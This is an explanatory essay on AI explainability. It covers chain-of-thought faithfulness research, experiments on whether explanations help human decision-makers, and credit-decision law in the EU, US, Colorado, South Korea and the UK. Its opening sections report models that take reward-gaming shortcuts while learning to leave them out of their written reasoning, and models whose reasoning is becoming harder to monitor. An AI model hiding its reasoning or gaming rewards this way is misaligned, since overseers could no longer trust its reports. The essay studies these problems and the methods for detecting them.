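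Signs of the hint also appear inside the network before it writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained small programs called probes to predict from a model's internal values whether it would use a hint. Probes that ran before the model had written a word did as well as a language model that read the entire reasoning, and probes that ran afterwards did better. Wang, He and colleagues build on the same idea in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). Their method translates the network's internal values into words at each step of the reasoning, tracks how these change from layer to layer, and uses the pattern to detect where the written account differs from the computation. Such tools can flag a doubtful explanation, but they don't supply the true one.

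### What happens when training punishes candour

Developers can damage a model's written reasoning without meaning to. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalized a model for taking shortcuts to earn a high grade without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. The penalty probably caused this change, because in a comparable run where it no longer had access to the reasoning,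 the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The penalty mostly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, since the openly stated ones fell from about 89 to 80 while the unstated ones rose from 11 to 46.

A lender could make the same mistake by training a model never to mention an applicant's district. The model might still use the district in its decisions and learn to give other reasons.

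Written reasoning may also become less informative for reasons unrelated to penalties. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says this reasoning is readable because the models first trained on human text, and recommends preparing for a time when it is no longer a reliable guide. That time may be close. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model can do far more than its predecessor without writing anything down and has more control over what it does write. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as conceding that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

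Some researchers still defend written reasoning as a safety tool, arguing that it can be useful even when it is incomplete. A company that reads a million reasoning texts and finds a third of the misconduct in them has learned a lot. That is a good argument for monitoring, but not for using written reasoning to explain single decisions, because the person affected gets only one explanation, which may not be true of their case.

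### Training a model to report on itself

If training can teach a model to hide its reasons, it may also be able to teach a model to disclose them. But researchers can only reward a true explanation if they know the model's reason, and nobody knows that for a real decision. They therefore train on cases where they have planted the reason themselves.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* describes verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to acknowledge the influence of planted cues. After further training that rewarded shortcuts, the rate of undetected shortcuts was 6%, compared with 88% without the method. The model could still take shortcuts, but it usually disclosed them in its reasoning.

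In a 2025 experiment closer to the bank's problem, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between loans, flats and holidays according to set weights, such as counting one feature twice as much as another. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. The model could still report the weights with some accuracy, and training it to report them made it more accurate, even for kinds of choices that this training had not covered. In December 2025 OpenAI described a scheme in which a model follows its answer with a "confession" of any rules it broke. The training program grades the confession only for honesty, so admitting a broken rule doesn't lower the grade for the answer.

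The natural language autoencoders described earlier don't need a planted reason, because the training program can check each description against the model's internal values. But the descriptions can contain invented details, and they don't show how the model reached its decision.

With all these methods, honesty on planted cases may not carry over to real ones. The hint test can't settle whether it does, partly because it counts only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that had learned to write "the hint influenced me" every time would score 100%. A fair test would also include hints that made no difference and count how often the model wrongly cited them as an influence.

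One way to make a written explanation true by design is to use it to make the decision. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and an ordinary computer runs it to get the answer. A bank could have a model write its lending rule as a program, then use only the program to decide on Dana. She could check every line, as she can with the tree. But the program wouldn't show why the model wrote it rather than another, and the method can't handle questions that nobody knows how to put into code.

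## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Arguments for requiring explanations usually assume that people can use them. A loan officer might read one and notice that the AI system was wrong about Dana, or Dana might use one to get her refusal overturned. Researchers have tested the loan officer's case in dozens of experiments where people make decisions with advice from an AI system.

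### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 of these studies in a meta-analysis. People who received an AI prediction with an explanation did better than people who worked without help, by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). But most of this gain came from the prediction. Those who received both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the prediction alone (7,706 participants). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is less than one percentage point.

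Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based partly on whether it reported how it assigned people to groups. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias. In those with a low risk, it was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

When Haag removed five outlying results, the rest were fairly consistent, with a gain of 0.10, so the small average doesn't seem to come from large gains in some studies offsetting large losses in others. But within a single study, an explanation can still help with some cases and do harm with others.

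### Agreeing with the AI when it is wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in experiments with 1,626 people recruited online. The participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In earlier experiments the AI had usually been far more accurate than people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one of these, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, which was still less than the 87% the AI achieved by itself.

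Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that mattered most according to LIME or phrases that one of the researchers had picked. For the logic questions, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. They tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

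The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight. Suppose an explanation persuades somebody to accept one more of the AI's right answers and one more of its wrong ones. The person's score stays the same, but they catch one fewer of the eight mistakes. Accepting a machine's bad advice is called overreliance. It is a serious problem if the loan officer's job is to catch the system's errors.

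On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

### A readable model can distract people

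An interpretable model needs no post-hoc explanation like the LIME highlights, so it might help people more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

The model was a weighted sum, and it gave everyone the same price for each apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the result. The model used two facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms) for some participants and eight for others.

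People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, even though most participants would have done better by copying the model.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. Participants who could see the formula had the information to work this out, yet they corrected the price less than participants with the black box did. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's price by about the same amount.

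The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared when an on-screen note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. A bank that adopts an interpretable model may therefore also need to flag unusual applicants, or have its staff form a view before they see the score. These participants were laypeople, though, and a professional valuer might have noticed the three bathrooms anyway.

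Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, questioned whether people find interpretable models easier to understand than black boxes. They surveyed 168 people working in education about a model that predicts which students will fail, and 168 in real estate about one that predicts house prices. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a weighted sum) and one black box, with or without SHAP values. For each model, participants had to predict its output for one case and name its most important input.

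People did about equally well with both kinds of model, and they rated the interpretable ones more confusing. They did worst at naming the decision tree's most important input, because they often chose the one the tree tested first.

This result is weaker than it looks. Everyone saw a list of how much each input mattered overall, so the black boxes weren't completely opaque. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, which makes a real difference easy to miss. Bell and colleagues also admit that the question about the most important input confused people, since it showed a single student or house but asked about the whole model. Their survey does show that seeing a tree diagram isn't enough for people to understand a model. Together with the apartment experiments, where people found the eight-fact formula much harder to predict than the two-fact one, it suggests that a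 model has to be very small before laypeople benefit from seeing how it works.

### Learning when to trust the system

Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies in which people worked with an AI, comparing each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people got explanations but no feedback on their answers, the team did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for this figure includes zero.

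Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't, so the difference may come from the tasks. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still helped no more than showing the AI's confidence alone. A bank would also struggle to give such feedback, because a loan can take years to fail and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

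Some recent results are more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice based on several types of data, in which written explanations made people more likely to follow good advice and reject bad advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and people's ability to overrule the AI when it was wrong did not measurably decline.

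People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, while it misled them on 1.7%. An explanation could help in a setting like that just by making people agree with the AI more often. Overreliance isn't inevitable either. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI tool to check court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, and gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad. But the study compared people with and without the tool, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped.

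### Doctors

Reviews of medical research sound more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 34 studies that measured the effect on doctors' decisions. Twenty-three reported an improvement, and four found no change. In one study, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that also supplied heat maps.

However, most of these studies compared doctors before and after they saw the AI's output, so the improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, as Haag's figure of 0.52 does. In 24 of 33 assessments, the review found that explanations also raised doctors' trust or confidence. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate link between explainability and trust across 90 studies.

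More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that ten reported overreliance or similar biases, with doctors sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than those with the eight-fact black box, but they followed it no more closely.

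Checking the evidence may be a better safeguard than reading the AI's explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more said they relied on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already distrust the AI may prefer to look at the evidence.

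### Developers, professionals, applicants and regulators

An explanation that is useless to a loan officer might still help someone else. According to *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020), researchers have proposed most explanation methods without a clear use or user in mind. At least four kinds of people might receive an explanation: the developer who builds a model, the professional who uses it, the person it affects and the regulator who checks it.

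The best evidence that explanations help is for developers. Readable models and explanations exposed the asthma term in Caruana's pneumonia model, the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, and the training data behind a language model's replies in Russian. In each case, someone could then confirm the fault. Haag excluded this kind of use, so the small average gain doesn't apply to it.

But these are success stories, not trials, and they don't show how often developers look at an explanation and miss a fault. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much.

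There is more experimental evidence about professional users than about other groups, and it shows that explanations add little benefit beyond the prediction itself. Many of the participants were not professionals, however. Bansal and Poursabzi-Sangdeh both recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI, so a trained loan officer might do better than these results suggest.

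For someone in Dana's position, the important outcome is whether an explanation helps her correct a mistake, challenge the refusal or get a loan later. None of these experiments measured that, even when the subject was lending. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) studied how different explanations affect people's decisions. The 288 participants used an AI-assisted loan approval system, according to *New UMUAI Paper* (CG3HCI, 2025), an announcement from Cau and Spano's research group. They measured outcomes including the accuracy of participants' decisions, their reliance on the AI and their mental effort, all of which concern the lender.

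Haag's result for counterfactuals, a difference of −0.02 standard deviations, doesn't show whether they help applicants either, because the participants were trying to classify cases correctly. "You would have been accepted with debts of 40%" may help little with classification but still tell Dana what to change. Researchers could test this directly by giving refused applicants different explanations at random, then counting how many in each group successfully challenged the decision or qualified within a year.

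A regulator has to find faults that the bank may not want to reveal. The apartment experiments are discouraging, since people missed an error even though they could see the formula that caused it, but a regulator would have more time and training. Slack's experiment with a deceptive model tested explanation tools, not human inspectors. Researchers could test inspectors by planting faults in several models and counting how many the inspectors find with and without explanations.

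### What the public wants

People may want an explanation even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples in both countries rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave higher ratings when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce.

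The researchers then asked people to place a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, slightly more when the stakes were high. But the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have disagreed. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which the researchers admit may have made it more attractive.

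People who have had time to think also seem to want different things in different fields. In 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the question. They chose between three systems:

- a set of rules written by experts, which was right 75% of the time and could explain its decisions clearly
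- a random forest, which was right 85% of the time, like a human expert, and could give a partial explanation
- a deep network, which was right 95% of the time and could give no explanation

Among the jurors, 86% chose the deep network for diagnosing strokes and 92% chose it for deciding who should get a kidney transplant. They valued explanations as much as accuracy or more for choosing job applicants to interview and for deciding which minor offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme instead of to court. Jurors who favoured explanations said that these help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find.

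Lending probably belongs with hiring. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered 468 people a similar choice between systems with 75%, 85% and 95% accuracy, this time for an organisation to use. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in either credit or hiring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. Still, the field and how the researchers presented the choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in answers.

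The jurors and Hunsicker's participants had to give up 20 percentage points of accuracy to get a full explanation, and Nussberger's slider went all the way to a useless system. The researchers who ran the juries chose figures that made the options clearly different rather than figures that matched real systems. On loan files and similar tables, using an EBM sacrifices much less performance, roughly three more wrongly ordered pairs in a hundred on TabArena. A survey that offered people this smaller trade-off might find much more support for interpretable models, including in medicine.

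## What does the law already require?

Lawmakers have already decided some of the questions in the surveys. Existing laws impose three duties that people often confuse. A duty to disclose the general logic would require the bank to tell applicants which facts its model uses and roughly how. A duty to give reasons would require it to tell Dana why it refused her a loan. A design duty requires whoever builds the model to make the system understandable to some group of people before anyone applies for a loan.

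A bank can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. A general leaflet about the model wouldn't tell Dana whether her three late payments had counted against her. The bank could give her a true reason for its refusal even if none of its staff could follow the network that made the decision. And a readable decision tree could satisfy a design duty without the bank ever showing it to her.

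### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lists what they can demand later. All three lists include "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22.

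Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

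None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71, which is part of the preamble, does refer to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital doesn't create a right by itself.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble. They also argued that a notice under Article 13 usually comes before any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they thought it should also require only a general description.

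Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights. Dana can't sensibly contest a refusal without knowing what caused it, and Article 15 lets her request information after the refusal. The dispute was therefore over whether the same words must mean the same thing when read at different times. It stayed open for years because the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on EU law, had not ruled on it.

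### Who decides when a bank buys a score?

The court first had to deal with the fact that one company calculates a credit score and another uses it to decide on a loan. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied the score and the bank refused the loan.

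If SCHUFA was right that only the bank had made a decision, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the bank didn't know SCHUFA's formula. On 7 December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court didn't say how strongly, so a lender that gives real weight to other evidence may still fall outside Article 22, as may the agency that supplies its scores.

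### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the older dispute on 27 February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet for the logic behind the assessment. An Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by not providing meaningful information, or at least by not giving sufficient reasons why it couldn't. When the customer tried to have that ruling enforced, the court responsible for enforcement asked the Court of Justice what exactly Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over.

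The court required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation has to let the customer understand which personal data the company used and how. It also has to be concise and easy to follow, so the court ruled that neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough.

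The bank therefore couldn't satisfy Dana by printing the 10,601 numbers in its network. The same reasoning probably applies to readable models. An engineer could fully understand an additive model from its formula, but most applicants would need someone to put it into words. The court suggested that it could be appropriate, though not compulsory, to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

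BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, says in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the court recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of specific automated decisions. Selbst and Powles were right on this point. The word "actually" also matters, because an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't match the computation doesn't describe the principles the company applied. But the judgment sets no standard for approximations such as LIME's straight line, so it is unclear how closely a post-hoc explanation has to match the model.

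Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company withholding information for this reason must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. This procedure would have helped Eric Loomis, because a judge could have demanded the secret weights behind his COMPAS scores and decided how much he should see.

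In March 2025, soon after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial services to draw its attention to the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, so the court's reasoning does not cover decisions in which a loan officer really weighs the network's advice. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including a rewritten Article 22, but the law firm White & Case reported after July 2026 that these were still under negotiation (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

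### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for their decisions since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, also entitles applicants to a written statement of specific reasons when a lender takes "adverse action". This includes refusing credit, closing an account and refusing to raise a credit limit. Unlike Article 22, the duty covers decisions by people as well as by machines. But it applies only to credit, so it could not have helped Loomis.

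The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, after proposing changes in November 2025 to the provisions on proof of discrimination, discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. The proposal did not change the rule on giving reasons.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) gathers the main requirements. A lender can't just tell Dana that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Its reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle her. The official example is "age of automobile". But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it could write "length of employment"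 without mentioning the two-year cut-off. The European judgment goes further here by requiring an account of how the company used the data.

Regulation B also leaves lenders a choice that can change the answer. Its official commentary accepts several ways of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. One compares the applicant with all applicants, factor by factor, and another compares her with those who only just passed. Dana has six points on the bank's score, and anyone with four or fewer gets a loan. With invented but possible averages, the two methods work out like this:

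| Factor | Dana's points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Debt | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Time in the job | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Late payments are the most important reason under one method and the least important under the other, even though the model is simple enough to work out on paper. Dana might hear about all three factors under either method. But the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so with a 30-factor model, the choice of method could determine whether she hears about late payments at all.

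Neither method works directly on a neural network, because the network doesn't assign points to separate factors. The bank would need a post-hoc method such as SHAP to produce something comparable. The circular doesn't forbid this, but a footnote says that such explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular concludes that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is not a defence.

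The circular's current authority is less clear. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau withdrew it on 12 May 2025, but the bureau's web page still shows the full text with no notice of withdrawal. A second circular, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), added that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal one. The bureau's page for that circular has only a note that the bureau has archived the content.

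*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade outlet National Mortgage Professional, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. Its number and contents are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that the outlet may have misdated the older document.

The withdrawal changes little for Dana. The circulars interpreted rules in the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary, and withdrawing them didn't repeal those rules. A lender that can't find out why its network rejected her application still can't give her the accurate reasons the rules require. The withdrawal does remove a public warning that the federal regulator would enforce the rules against lenders that use black boxes.

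### A duty to build systems that people can interpret

The GDPR and the American rules apply to what the bank tells people about its decisions. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also regulates how companies build certain systems. Its strictest general requirements are for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are listed in Annex III, which covers uses in areas including hiring, education, policing and the courts. The list includes credit scoring of individuals but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

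Article 13 imposes a true design duty on developers. They must make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, so the duty protects the bank, not Dana. If the bank built its own network, it would be both developer and deployer and would owe the duty to itself.

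How much this requires depends on what it means to "interpret" an output. On a modest reading, a loan officer must know what a 36% risk means, how often such predictions are wrong, and for which applicants the model is unreliable. A black box with a good manual could meet that standard. On a stricter reading, the officer must also be able to see why Dana got 36% and not 10%. That would rule out many networks unless they came with faithful explanations.

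The wording tends to favour the modest reading, that not every high-risk system has to explain its outputs. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and the instructions for use must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". That phrase would make little sense if every high-risk system had to have this ability.

Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The staff in charge must understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and be able to overrule it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Explanations did not reliably reduce this tendency in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Under the article, developers must take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that lawmakers expected some high-risk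 systems to be black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

None of this binds the bank yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The reasons given in its preamble are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

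Older systems get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a credit model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could in principle keep an old black box indefinitely, though the model would gradually lose accuracy without updates.

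### Has the AI Act's right to an explanation begun?

Article 86 of the same Act gives someone in Dana's position the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

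Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It would cover a case where a loan officer reads the network's score and then refuses the loan, which is probably common. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. For this reason, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, expects in a published analysis that Article 86 will remain secondary to the GDPR. In practice, it would mainly apply to decisions in which a human took a real part.

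The text doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision, so a bank might tell Dana only that an officer had relied on a high risk score. BEUC, which campaigns for consumers, argues that the standard from the phone contract case should apply here too, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both exist to help people enforce their rights. Its reading isn't binding. BEUC also wants deployers to explain such decisions without being asked.

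The EU did not postpone the right to an explanation, which started on 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the design duty. That date has to be inferred from Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates. In the amended version, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article sets another date, and the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a page showing the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Article 113 sets no later date for that chapter.

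A bank can still argue that it owes Dana nothing yet, because Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. On this reading, no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027. The argument isn't conclusive, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and the annex itself has no later application date.

The other argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), the whole Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems that predate the new start date, December 2027, only if the design changes significantly after that date. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers, such as banks that use credit models. Every credit model now in use predates December 2027, so, read literally, the article exempts those banks from Article 86 as well. Lawmakers may not have intended this. The preamble presents the exemption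 as extra time for the companies that supply the systems, and explaining a decision doesn't require anyone to redesign a product. But the wording favours the bank, so for now Dana would do better to rely on the GDPR if her refusal was fully automated.

### Colorado, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, assess the systems' impact, and tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

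Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments and concentrates on disclosure (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision, so a company can't avoid it by having a human sign the letter. After an adverse outcome, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it, explain how to get more information, and tell people that they can correct false data and ask for human review (Brightmine, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

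A description of the technology's part in a decision may not explain why the decision was made. Colorado's attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027, and those rules could make the duty more or less demanding. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), so an applicant who received a useless description couldn't sue under it.

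South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for screening loans and job applicants. Companies must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used for training. But they have to explain only as much as is technically feasible, so a Korean lender could argue that its network's complexity reduces what it has to explain. Under American credit law, a lender that can't identify its reasons is in breach of its duty.

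The United Kingdom has loosened the rules on automated decisions that it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, generally permits the significant automated decisions that Article 22 restricted, but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People must still receive information about such decisions and be able to contest them and obtain human intervention. British law also retains the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The phone contract judgment came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

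### Is a black box legal?

None of these laws forbids a model simply for being a black box, whether secrecy or complexity makes it opaque. The AI Act does ban some systems, including those that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. But that ban depends on how a system is used, so it would also apply to a points score that anyone could work out on paper.

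Some of the laws can make it unlawful to use a particular black box. This happens under American credit law if the lender can't give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and under the GDPR if a company can't describe how a fully automated system used someone's data. Complexity is no excuse under either law. Companies can also rely on secrecy less than they once could, at least in the EU, because they have to open their files to a court or regulator.

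But a lender doesn't need a readable model to comply. It can give a counterfactual, or a list of the factors that counted most under a stated method, as long as it can check that these are accurate. That is much easier than understanding the whole network. From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act could require more of new systems if courts or technical standards adopt the ambitious reading of "interpret". Even then, the lender could choose a network without first finding out whether an EBM predicts defaults as well.

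## Should the law demand explainable systems?

A bank that gives Dana its true reasons for refusing her has met most of its current legal duties, whatever kind of model it used. Some people want the law to go further and require systems that people can understand, at least for serious decisions. Rudin proposes an equal-accuracy rule, which would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model is just as accurate. Others would ban black boxes from some fields even where that made decisions less accurate, and their opponents reply that such a ban could lead to deaths.

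Both sides tend to argue from the example that suits them, so it helps to test each argument on three cases. In a hospital, a deep network marks a scan as a probable tumour, and a doctor orders a biopsy. In a bank, a model refuses Dana a loan. In a court, a judge denies a defendant bail because a risk tool predicts that he would be arrested again if released. The patient and the hospital both want the right diagnosis. Dana's interests partly conflict with the bank's. The defendant, unlike a loan applicant, can't choose to go elsewhere.

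### Knowing what to contest

The most common argument for explainable systems runs like this:

1. People should be able to get a mistaken decision corrected.
2. They can't show that a decision is mistaken unless they know its grounds.
3. If nobody can follow a system, nobody can state the grounds of its decisions.
4. So the law should keep such systems out of serious decisions.

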